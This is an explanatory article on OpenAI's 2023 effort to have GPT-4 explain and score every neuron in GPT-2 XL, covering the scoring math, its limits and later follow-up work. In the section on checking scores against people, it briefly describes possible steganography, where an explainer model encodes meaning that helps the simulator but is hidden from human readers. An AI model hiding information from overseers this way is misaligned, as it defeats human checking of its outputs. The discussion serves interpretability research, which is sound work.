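# Automated explanation scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

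## GPT-2 XL's neurons and why OpenAI tried to explain them all

On 9 May 2023, OpenAI researchers published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), an attempt to describe in plain English what every neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. OpenAI had released GPT-2 XL in 2019. GPT-4, the company's newest model at the time, wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, which sit between its attention layers. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's behaviour from its description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how well the prediction matched the neuron's actual behaviour. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported explanations that scored at least 0.8 for somewhat over 1,000 neurons, where 1 would be a perfect correlation between predicted and actual behaviour.

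The project is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks inside models. OpenAI's practical reason was that a model's outputs may not show whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception.

### What a neuron computes

GPT-2 XL is the largest version of GPT-2, a model that continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), a later study of the same neurons, reports that the model has about 1.5 billion parameters across 48 layers and was trained on 8 million web pages.

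The model turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes it through 48 layers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the two parts of each layer in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

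The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula for a whole MLP layer in matrix form. Written as a sum over the layer's neurons, it becomes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{b}_{out} + \sum_{j} a_j\,\mathbf{w}_{out}^{j}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one token, after a normalisation step, and $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$. The vector $\mathbf{w}_{out}^{j}$ holds that neuron's output weights, and $\mathbf{b}_{out}$ is a bias that the whole layer shares. Each neuron also has its own input weights $\mathbf{w}_{in}^{j}$ and its own input bias $b_{in}^{j}$. The model learned all of these numbers in training. The activation comes out of them by way of the activation function $\sigma$, which acts on each neuron's number separately:

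$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{in}^{j}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_{in}^{j}), \qquad \sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This particular $\sigma$ has the name GELU.

So the neuron does three things at every token:

- It multiplies each of the 1,600 incoming numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The sum is large when the residual stream points in roughly the direction of the neuron's input weights.
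- It passes the sum through GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost alone and flattens large negative ones to nearly nothing. A sum of 3 comes out as about 2.996, and a sum of −3 as about −0.004. (Small negative sums come out slightly negative, never below about −0.17.)
- It multiplies its output weights by the result and adds that vector to the residual stream.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron as reading from the residual stream and writing back to it. When the neuron's activation is near zero, it writes almost nothing.

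A neuron's activation is one number per token, taken after GELU. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a smaller GPT-2 model that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. On the text "Paris, London and Rome", its activation would be high on "London" and close to zero on every other token.

Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has 6,400 such neurons, for a total of 307,200. Each neuron has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights, so together they account for about 983 million parameters, close to two thirds of the model. A complete account of the neurons would therefore explain much of GPT-2 XL, although it would leave out attention. OpenAI's explanations cover only which text makes $a_j$ high, not how the output weights then affect the rest of the computation.

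### Why a single neuron might mean something

The formula doesn't guarantee that one neuron corresponds to one idea. In *New OpenAI paper*, a thread about the release on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked why a quantity the model tracks should correspond to a single neuron rather than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

The activation function is the usual explanation for why individual neurons might represent single concepts. Suppose two unrelated concepts share a neuron, and one raises the neuron's input while the other lowers it. If the total is negative, GELU outputs a value close to zero, and most of the information about the first concept is lost. This creates some pressure during training to keep concepts on separate neurons. The same argument doesn't apply to mixtures of neurons, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately.

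Gurnee and colleagues measured something close to the strength of this pull. They took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and looked for neurons in one model whose activations closely tracked those of some neuron in each of the others. As a baseline, they did the same with random mixtures of neurons. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, a little over 1%, beat the baseline by more than 0.5 in correlation. In the small one, about 4% did. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Individual neurons are evidently sometimes a better unit than random mixtures, but the test doesn't show that the other 96 to 99% are meaningless, since a neuron may be meaningful in one model and have no counterpart in another.

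### Monosemantic, polysemantic, superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing. The comma neuron is about as clear an example as anyone has found. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists other candidates that OpenAI's team found in GPT-2 XL: a neuron for "together" but only after "get", one for things done correctly, and one that fires when a sequence breaks its own pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. These are only candidates because a neuron that seems to respond to one thing in the text where it fires most strongly may respond more weakly to other things.

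A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) mentions neurons in image models that fire on clusters as different as poetry and dice. It also cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Jeff Wu, one of the two leaders of OpenAI's project, discussed the release in a TechCrunch article. According to the Korean version on Mobiinside, many neurons in GPT-2 XL fire on five or six different things with no pattern anyone can make out.

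According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic neurons exist because a model stores more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the model tracks, though Chan admits to having no good definition and to knowing of none. If a layer of 10,000 neurons stores a million features, some neurons must take part in more than one.

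A space of 10,000 dimensions can fit a million directions that are *nearly* perpendicular to one another, though they cannot all be exactly perpendicular. Reading off one feature therefore picks up only a little noise from each of the others. If most features are absent from most text, the noise rarely adds up to much.

People often use "polysemantic" and "superposition" interchangeably, and Chan wrote the post to correct this. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. To use Chan's numbers, if the layer of 10,000 neurons stored only ten features, each spread across many neurons, any single neuron would look polysemantic. There would be no superposition, though, and rotating the coordinates would recover all ten features cleanly, which no rotation could do for a million features. Chan still expects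 superposition to cause a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models. He says he has no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and no clear idea of what one would look like.

Polysemanticity of either origin is a problem for a project that writes one short sentence per neuron. If a neuron has five triggers, a sentence that covers one of them will miss the other four. OpenAI also suggested that a neuron might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Such a neuron's triggers would look just as unrelated to an observer.

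### Reading neurons by hand

Before 2023, the standard way to interpret a neuron was to run a large body of text through the model, read the passages on which the neuron's activation was highest, and try to name what they had in common. Public websites made this easier. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope shows such passages for language models, and OpenAI's Microscope does the equivalent for image models. Gurnee and colleagues list what this and related work had found in language models, including neurons for sentiment, for position in the text and for particular facts.

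At ten minutes per neuron, an optimistic pace for all but the obvious cases, one person working full-time would need about 51,000 hours, or some 25 years, to inspect GPT-2 XL's neurons by hand. GPT-2 XL is a small model, and OpenAI noted that manual inspection becomes hard to apply to larger networks, with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Some automatic methods existed, but Lee and colleagues note that several were built for image models, and that many of those for language models still needed people or could only detect simple things such as single tokens.

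Researchers have continued to study individual neurons closely since then, but the work is still slow. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines the final MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the family, and explains 27 neurons, leaving about 3,040 others in that layer unexplained. There is also more to label now, because many researchers study the outputs of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations in a larger set of more readable units. These networks can have millions of units, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and that is too many to read through by hand.

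### What OpenAI wanted from it

Besides saving labour, the project was meant to advance OpenAI's plan for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, set the goal of building a system aligned well enough to help solve all the remaining alignment problems. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves.

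The Decoder, a German AI news site, summarised the reasoning behind the last part. OpenAI expected new alignment problems to appear as AI advanced, so a fix designed in advance was unlikely to last. It also thought that checking research would be much easier for people than producing it, so human researchers could gradually move from doing the work to reviewing it. OpenAI conceded in the same document that it was "currently underinvested" in interpretability (quoted by the blogger dmm, 2022).

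The neuron project used a model to do the routine part of interpretability research. OpenAI placed it explicitly under the third part of the plan and argued that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development", since a better model should write better explanations without a redesign of the method. That argument was unproven, and the models that need explaining are growing too. OpenAI had already found that its technique did worse on larger models.

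Nick Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders devised the first way to test the explanations. Saunders and Wu led the project, and its ten authors also included Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* excerpted remarks to TechCrunch by Saunders, who managed the interpretability team. He said the aim was to anticipate problems with an AI system and to know that one can trust what the model is doing. In the long term, OpenAI hoped to examine its largest models for safety problems before and after release, but it said it was still far from detecting anything like dishonesty this way.

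One LessWrong commenter thought the approach could dramatically scale up interpretability by relieving a few top researchers, whose time was the main bottleneck, of low-level analysis. The same commenter said that many undergraduates could in theory do the job too, and worried that the result might be a "cute mountain of data" of no particular value. Another noted that, for now, the approach basically did not work.

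### Subject, explainer, simulator

The method uses models in three roles. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL, processes text while the researchers record the activations of the neurons they want to explain. The explainer, GPT-4, receives some of that text together with one neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives the explanation and new text, without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the real activations.

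The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces a successful example of the explainer's output. The explanation for neuron 131 in layer 5 was that it fires on citations, and its real activations matched this on a passage containing the reference "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)". Other explanations were less specific, such as one The Decoder quoted for a neuron that fires on references to "movies, characters, and entertainment".

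The simulator made the project possible at this size. GPT-4 could have written 307,200 plausible explanations without it, but people would have had to check them. Having a second model predict the neuron's activations from each explanation produces a grade without human involvement. The grade therefore depends on both models, and a correct explanation can score badly if the simulator applies it poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that OpenAI's simulators improved with size but had not reached human performance at the task.

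## How GPT-4 wrote an explanation and predicted a neuron's activity from it

### Choosing the excerpts

OpenAI first ran GPT-2 XL on text from the model's training data and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. According to Lee and colleagues, the sample was 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, or 3.84 million tokens. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so the full record contains about 1.2 trillion activations. For each neuron, OpenAI ranked the excerpts by their highest activation on any single token, and GPT-4 wrote the explanation from the top five alone.

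Atkinson and Feucht's course notes give different figures: 50,000 examples, with the top 20 used for the explanation. The prompts were too short to hold twenty excerpts. Lee and colleagues ran OpenAI's original code on 50 neurons and found that prompts averaged 2,338 tokens and that the format takes about four tokens for every token of text. Five excerpts therefore need about 1,280 tokens, while twenty would need about 5,120, more than twice the length of the whole prompt. Twenty may be the number of top excerpts that OpenAI kept per neuron, with some held back for testing. The prompt length doesn't show whether the sample was 60,000 or 50,000 excerpts, but Lee and colleagues are right about the five, which is some reason to prefer their 60,000. With either sample size, GPT-4 received at most about one in every 10,000 excerpts.

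OpenAI used the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly because most neurons are inactive on most text, and five random excerpts might contain nothing to explain. Atkinson and Feucht report that highly activating examples worked better than random ones.

The drawback is that the five top excerpts may show only one of the things a neuron does. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 5 on legal citations and 3 on cooking instructions. If at least five excerpts in the sample contain citations that activate it above 3, GPT-4 receives no cooking excerpts. Its explanation can then fit the excerpts well but miss part of what the neuron responds to.

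*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that in image models, a neuron's effect on the output was spread quite evenly across all inputs rather than concentrated in those that activated it most. That result may not carry over exactly to GPT-2 XL, but it makes it hard to assume that the weaker activations are just noise. OpenAI kept some of them but didn't give them to GPT-4 when it wrote the explanations. The project's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists random excerpts and samples from several activation quantiles among the released data.

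GPT-2 XL can read 1,024 tokens at once, so a neuron could depend on text 200 tokens back, which a 64-token excerpt would leave out.

### Rescaling the activations

Raw activations are awkward to put in a prompt. They have decimals, some are slightly negative, and one neuron may peak at 2 where another peaks at 20. OpenAI set the negative values to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10:

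$$r_t \approx 10 \cdot \frac{\max(a_t,\,0)}{a_{\max}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, and $a_{\max}$ is its highest activation in the excerpts shown. Removing the negative values changes GPT-2 XL's activations very little, because GELU barely goes below zero.

One of the neurons that OpenAI used as a worked example in its prompts shows what the conversion does. The excerpt is an announcement that a scientific journal is awarding a prize to a professor "in recognition of his seminal contributions" to biophysics. (The text isn't split into tokens the way GPT-2 splits it, so the neuron probably comes from another model. The procedure is the same.)

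| Text | Activation | Value in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "seminal" | 3.39 | 10 |
| "contributions" | 0.12 | 0 |
| a token in "Founding Editor" | 0.41 | 1 |
| "outstanding" | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every other token in the excerpt has an activation within 0.01 of zero and also becomes 0.

The conversion discards weak activations, like the 0.12 on "contributions", and the absolute size of the rest. Every neuron's highest value becomes 10, so a neuron that barely responds to anything appears in the prompt to respond as strongly as one with much larger activations.

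### The explanation prompt

OpenAI then put each excerpt into the prompt as a list, with one token per line followed by a tab and its value. The passage above would include these lines:

```
 his            0
 seminal        10
 contributions  0
 to             0
```

The prompt began with instructions and a few worked examples, followed by the list. In the instructions, the researchers told GPT-4 that each neuron responds to some particular thing in a short document, and that a higher value means a stronger match. They asked for a one-sentence summary that didn't list example words. The prompt ended with "this neuron activates for", and GPT-4 completed the phrase in at most 60 tokens.

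The default worked examples cover three neurons, and their text is mostly fragments of film reviews. The sample explanations are "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'", "words related to physical medical conditions" and "phrases related to community". They show GPT-4 how short and how general its explanation should be. Some of the raw activations in these examples are as low as −4, which no GELU neuron can produce, so OpenAI must have recorded them from something other than GPT-2 XL's neurons after GELU.

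OpenAI's model answer for the neuron in the table is "language related to something being groundbreaking". The neuron is strongly active on only one word in the prize announcement, so "the word 'seminal'" would fit that excerpt equally well. A second excerpt, in which the same neuron reached 2.15 on "pioneering", supports the broader explanation, but the researchers left it out of the prompt because it sometimes made the prompt too long. A GPT-2 XL neuron has five excerpts rather than one, which helps to distinguish broad explanations from narrow ones, though all five may contain the same word.

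GPT-4 can also make the opposite mistake and write an explanation that is too broad. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that explanations were overly broad. If the top excerpts all contain "don't stop", nearly every "stop" that GPT-4 receives has a high value next to it, so its explanation could cover "stop" in general. Excerpts with an ordinary "stop" and no activation would correct the mistake, but choosing excerpts by highest activation leaves them out. The zeros in the top excerpts give some evidence of what doesn't activate the neuron, but only for text near a strong activation.

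Asking GPT-4 for a one-sentence explanation makes this worse for polysemantic neurons. If the five excerpts show a neuron responding to both citations and cooking, GPT-4 may give a vague category that covers both. Atkinson and Feucht observe that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague.

With the default settings, GPT-4 samples its answer at a temperature of 1, which means it picks each word at random according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so two runs on the same neuron can give different explanations.

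Lee and colleagues criticised the format because a text with a number after every token is hard for a person to follow, and they tested more natural layouts. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing model internals, still offers a version of OpenAI's prompt modified for newer models and longer context windows, on its *oai_token-act-pair* page.

### Predicting activations from the explanation

The simulator uses the explainer's phrase to predict the neuron's activation, on a scale from 0 to 10, for every token of an excerpt that wasn't used to write the phrase. Any pattern the explainer detected but left out of the phrase isn't passed on to the simulator.

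OpenAI's code can have GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations one token at a time. Each prompt contains the text up to a certain token, and GPT-4 predicts the activation on that token. A 64-token excerpt takes 64 separate prompts, each with its own copy of the instructions and worked examples.

OpenAI also found a way to get all 64 predictions from one prompt. This works because a language model like GPT-4 computes probabilities for the next token at every position in the text it processes. Continuing the text normally requires only the probabilities at the last position, but the others can also be read if the API returns them.

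So the researchers wrote out the whole excerpt in the usual format, but with the word "unknown" in place of every activation:

```
 his            unknown
 seminal        unknown
 contributions  unknown
```

They then set the API to generate no new tokens and return, for each position in the prompt, the 15 tokens to which GPT-4 gave the highest probability. After "seminal" and its tab, the next token in the prompt is "unknown", but GPT-4 also gives some probability to the numbers that could have appeared there instead, and those probabilities are the prediction.

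This method would fail if GPT-4 gave all its probability to "unknown" on every line. The worked examples prevent this because they usually begin with a run of "unknown" and then switch to real numbers, after ten tokens in one example and three in another. Since the switch could come at any point, GPT-4 gives some probability to a number on every line of the new excerpt.

To turn the probabilities into a prediction, the program discards everything except the numbers from 0 to 10, rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1, and takes the average:

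$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_t(k)}$$

Here $p_t(k)$ is the probability GPT-4 assigns to the number $k$ after token $t$, counted as zero if $k$ isn't among the 15 most likely tokens.

To continue with the "groundbreaking" neuron, suppose that GPT-4 gives these probabilities after "seminal" (the figures are invented, to show the arithmetic):

| Next token | Probability | After discarding "unknown" |
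|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 0.90 | – |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The simulated value is 0 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.4 = 8.3, and the real value is 10. GPT-4 gave "unknown" by far the highest probability of any continuation, but that doesn't affect the simulated value.

The average keeps information that a single best guess would lose. If GPT-4 gives 0 a probability of 70% and 10 a probability of 30%, the best guess is 0, the same as for a token that is certainly irrelevant, but the average is 3. An example in OpenAI's code file *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py* has a 10% chance of 0, a 70% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2, which averages to 1.1. The same file includes a warning that this scale is arbitrary and that simulated values should not be read as real activations. They must first be converted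 to real units. If a simulated 1 corresponds to a real activation of 0.5, the 1.1 becomes 0.55. The explanation score doesn't need this conversion because it is a correlation.

In the one-pass method, GPT-4 predicts each activation from the token and the text before it, which is also the only text available to the neuron in GPT-2 XL. Because every earlier activation is marked "unknown", a bad prediction on one token can't affect GPT-4's prediction on the next.

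### Where the simulator goes wrong

A short phrase usually describes what a neuron responds to without specifying which token it is active on. OpenAI's worked example for the explanation "words related to physical medical conditions" contains "cardiac arrest". The real activation is 4.46 on "arrest" and slightly below zero on "cardiac". The explanation gives a simulator no reason to predict this, and "cardiac" is arguably the more medical word.

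The comma neuron is an even more extreme case, because it is active on the token *after* the comma. Given the explanation "commas", a simulator would predict high activity on the commas, one token too early each time, so its predictions would be almost entirely wrong even though the explanation was nearly right.

Other errors come from context. For the neuron that responds to "together" only after "get", the simulator has to check earlier lines before it gives "together" a high value, in a text broken into one token per line. If the explanation omits this condition, the simulator has no indication that "get" matters. The simulator also tends to give high values to words that fit a broad explanation. The "groundbreaking" neuron's activation is zero on "outstanding accomplishments", the last words of the prize announcement, but a simulator could easily and reasonably give "outstanding" a 3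 or a 4. The "movies, characters, and entertainment" explanation from The Decoder leaves even more room for such errors, since it fits film titles, actors' names and the word "movie".

Some prediction errors come from tokenization rather than from misunderstanding. GPT-2 XL and the simulator may divide text into tokens differently, and Bills and colleagues thank Cathy Yeh for noticing tokenization concerns in their code. One known problem arises because the prompt puts each token on a new line. When the simulator's tokenizer merges that line break with the token that follows, the program can't read a prediction and records a zero. This is most likely when the token is itself a line break, so a neuron that responds to line breaks could get predictions of zero where it is most active, even with a perfect explanation.

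### What it cost

Most of the expense comes from the calls to GPT-4, since running GPT-2 XL over 3.84 million tokens is cheap. The format makes the prompts longer because it adds a tab, a number and a line break to every token of text. At 2,338 tokens per prompt, writing one explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons takes about 718 million tokens.

Testing the explanations takes more tokens than writing them. By the same four-to-one ratio, a 64-token excerpt takes up about 256 tokens in a simulation prompt. The default worked examples add nearly 600, and the instructions bring the total to about 1,000. Each test excerpt needs its own prompt, so testing on three excerpts already takes more tokens than writing the explanation did. With ten excerpts per neuron, all of GPT-2 XL would need about 3 billion tokens. The one-pass method matters so much at this scale because asking about one token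 at a time would require 64 times as many prompts.

The one-pass method needs an API that returns probabilities for the prompt itself, and outside researchers soon found that they couldn't get these for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator instead. Even with that model, they developed a more efficient substitute for simulation so that they could compare prompts on more neurons.

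The cost grows with the number of units to explain. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2, while its own pipeline would cost between $1,300 and $8,500. Part of the saving comes from asking a model whether a whole passage contains the feature, which is easier than simulating the feature's activity token by token. This task needs fewer worked examples and far fewer tokens, and a smaller, faster model can do it reliably.

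## How the score is calculated and what it leaves out

After the simulation, every token in the test excerpts has two numbers: the activation that GPT-2 XL produced and the value that GPT-4 predicted. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between them, the ordinary statistical measure of how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Over $N$ tokens it is

$$\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}(a_t-\mu_a)(\hat{s}_t-\mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

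Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat{s}_t$ is the simulated one. Their means over the scored tokens are $\mu_a$ and $\mu_s$, and their standard deviations are $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$. A token raises the correlation when both values are above their means or both are below, and lowers it when they fall on opposite sides. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1.

### A worked example

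Suppose a neuron's activations on eight tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0. The means are 2.125 and 2. The third token contributes (9 − 2.125) × (8 − 2) = 41.25 to the sum, the seventh contributes 29.25, and the other six contribute 23.5 between them, for a total of 94. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 94.875 for the real activations and 96 for the simulated ones. The factors of $N$ cancel, so

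$$\rho = \frac{94}{\sqrt{94.875 \times 96}} \approx 0.98$$

Changing the simulation shows which mistakes are expensive:

| Simulated activations | What is different | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 | – | 0.98 |
| 0, **8**, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 | a false alarm on the second token | 0.72 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, **0**, 0 | a miss on the seventh token | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0 | everything a tenth of the size | 0.98 |

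Predicting an activation that doesn't occur lowers the score about as much as missing one that does. The simulator's scale is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the score, because shrinking every prediction by the same factor shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the score either.

The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in the real activations that the simulation accounts for, after the best possible rescaling and shift. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) A score of 0.8 therefore means the simulation accounts for 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.15 means it accounts for 2.25%. The higher score is about five times the lower one and accounts for about 28 times as much variance.

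OpenAI pooled the tokens from all the test excerpts and computed one correlation, instead of averaging a separate correlation for each excerpt. If the simulator correctly predicts zero throughout an excerpt where the neuron is inactive, that excerpt's own correlation is undefined because $\sigma_s$ is zero. The pooled correlation still includes that excerpt, and wrongly predicting activation there would lower the score.

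### Top excerpts and random excerpts

The 64% applies only to the text that was scored, so it depends on which excerpts were chosen. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, report that OpenAI used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. In addition to this top-and-random score, OpenAI calculated a random-only score.

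The random-only score is the better guide to what a neuron does in general, because random excerpts are a fair sample of ordinary text. But most neurons are rarely active, and five random excerpts contain only 320 tokens. If a neuron is active on one token in a thousand, and those tokens are scattered evenly, the chance that it is active anywhere in the five excerpts is about 27%. Active tokens probably cluster, which would lower the chance. When the neuron is inactive throughout the excerpts, its real activations differ only by the tiny negative values that GELU lets through, so the correlation measures how well the simulator predicts noise.

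Adding top excerpts guarantees that the neuron is active somewhere. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for mixing top and random excerpts. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, so a low random-only score could mean either that GPT-4 is bad at explaining or that the neuron can't be explained in a sentence. OpenAI wanted the top-and-random score to give some indication of whether the method would work if someone solved polysemanticity.

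The random half of the mixture helps detect false positives. An explanation that is far too broad, such as "nouns", would lead to high predictions throughout the random excerpts and score badly.

The mixture is very different from ordinary text, though. For the neuron that is active on one token in a thousand, including five top excerpts raises the rate of active tokens to at least 5 in 640, about eight times higher. The scored variance comes mostly from the contrast between a few strong activations and everything else, so an explanation that gets those few right can account for most of it. Bills and colleagues likewise claim only that, according to GPT-4, an explanation scoring 0.8 captures most of what the neuron does on the text that activates it most strongly.

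### Putting the simulated activations back into GPT-2 XL

Correlation treats an explanation as a prediction of activations. It doesn't measure whether the errors matter to GPT-2 XL, whose later layers might be very sensitive to some activations and indifferent to others. OpenAI devised a more direct test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard of the two methods and give the formula:

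$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\hat{s}(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

The terms are:

- $m(x)$ is the unmodified model's output on text $x$, which is a probability for every possible next token at each position.
- $m(x,\,n=\hat{s}(x))$ is the output when neuron $n$ has its simulated activations.
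- $m(x,\,n=\mu)$ is the output when the neuron has the same activation on every token, namely its mean over all tokens.
- $\mathrm{AvgJSD}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two outputs, averaged over the positions in the text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

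$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ makes no difference.

Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-2 XL gives the next token "Moses" a probability of 80% at one position. Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean lowers the probability to 60%, and replacing it with the simulated activation lowers it to 75%. If all other tokens are treated as one alternative, the divergence from the original output is about 0.0242 with the mean and 0.0018 with the simulation. The score for this position alone would be 1 − 0.0018/0.0242, or about 0.93. The simulation shifts the probability by 5 percentage points, a quarter of the 20-point shift with the mean, but its divergence is about thirteen times smaller because divergence grows roughly with the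 square of the shift when shifts are small.

A perfect simulation scores 1. A simulation that disturbs the output as much as fixing the neuron at its mean scores 0, and one that disturbs it more scores below 0. Unlike the correlation, this score depends on the size of the predictions. Replacing a real activation of 8 with a simulated 0.8 changes the model's output, so the simulated values must be on the same scale as the real ones.

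Ablation scoring takes more compute, since GPT-2 XL has to process the text again with the modified neuron. OpenAI used correlation for most of its results instead. The paper's credits list ablation experiments by Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, the team found correlation to be a reasonable proxy. That is enough to compare large groups of neurons, but a particular explanation with a correlation of 0.8 won't necessarily preserve most of its neuron's effect. Correlation penalises equally large errors equally, even though an error may hardly change the output where GPT-2 XL gives one next token almost all the probability, and may change it a lot elsewhere.

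Later researchers have developed the interventional approach further. Paulo and colleagues proposed five ways of scoring explanations of sparse-autoencoder features that need less compute. One of them scores an explanation by the effects of intervening on the feature, and it could account for features that existing methods missed. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) applies the idea to many units at once. It replaces an MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that approximates the layer using more readable units, and has a language model predict each unit's activation from its explanation. The method then inserts these predictions into the original model, which should behave almost as before if the explanations are good. Researchers also still use correlation. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report their improvement over single-pass explanations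 as a higher activation correlation.

### Checking the score against people

GPT-4 both wrote and read the explanations, so they could contain what Atkinson and Feucht call steganography, in which a phrase helps the simulator for reasons no human reader could see. For example, an odd choice of words might lead GPT-4 to predict the right tokens while a person took it to mean something else. A useless explanation could then get a high score.

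To check for this, OpenAI had contractors evaluate explanations, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the higher-scoring ones. This makes it unlikely that high scores come mainly from a private code. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are true, because people can prefer a phrase that fits a neuron's strongest activations but is wrong about the rest of its behaviour.

### Wrong triggers that rarely occur

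Huang and colleagues show how an explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. Their example is a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The simulator predicts high activity on "2001", where the neuron is inactive, but this error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test excerpts.

Let $n$ be the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain "2001". One random excerpt lacks it with probability $1-n$, and five independent ones all lack it with probability $(1-n)^5$. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

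$$1-(1-n)^5 = 5n - 10n^2 + \dots \approx 5n$$

when $n$ is small.

| Share of excerpts with the wrong trigger | Chance that five random excerpts include it | Random excerpts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 3,000 |

Most specific words and phrases are rare, so for most wrong triggers the last row is closer to the truth than the first.

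Even when a random excerpt contains the wrong trigger, the penalty is small. Suppose each of the five top excerpts contains one "2000", the random ones contain none, and all the activations and predictions are the same size. One false alarm among the 640 tokens lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.91. Two lower it to 0.84, and it takes three to bring it below 0.8. If "2000" and "2001" were equally common in the corpus, the same explanation would have a correlation of only about 0.71 over the whole corpus.

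The calculation leaves out the top excerpts, which can also reveal the mistake. A passage that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001, and the simulator's false alarm would then appear in the same passage as the neuron's real activation. The years are therefore a fairly easy case for OpenAI's score. The score is worse at detecting wrong triggers that occur in a different kind of text from the right ones.

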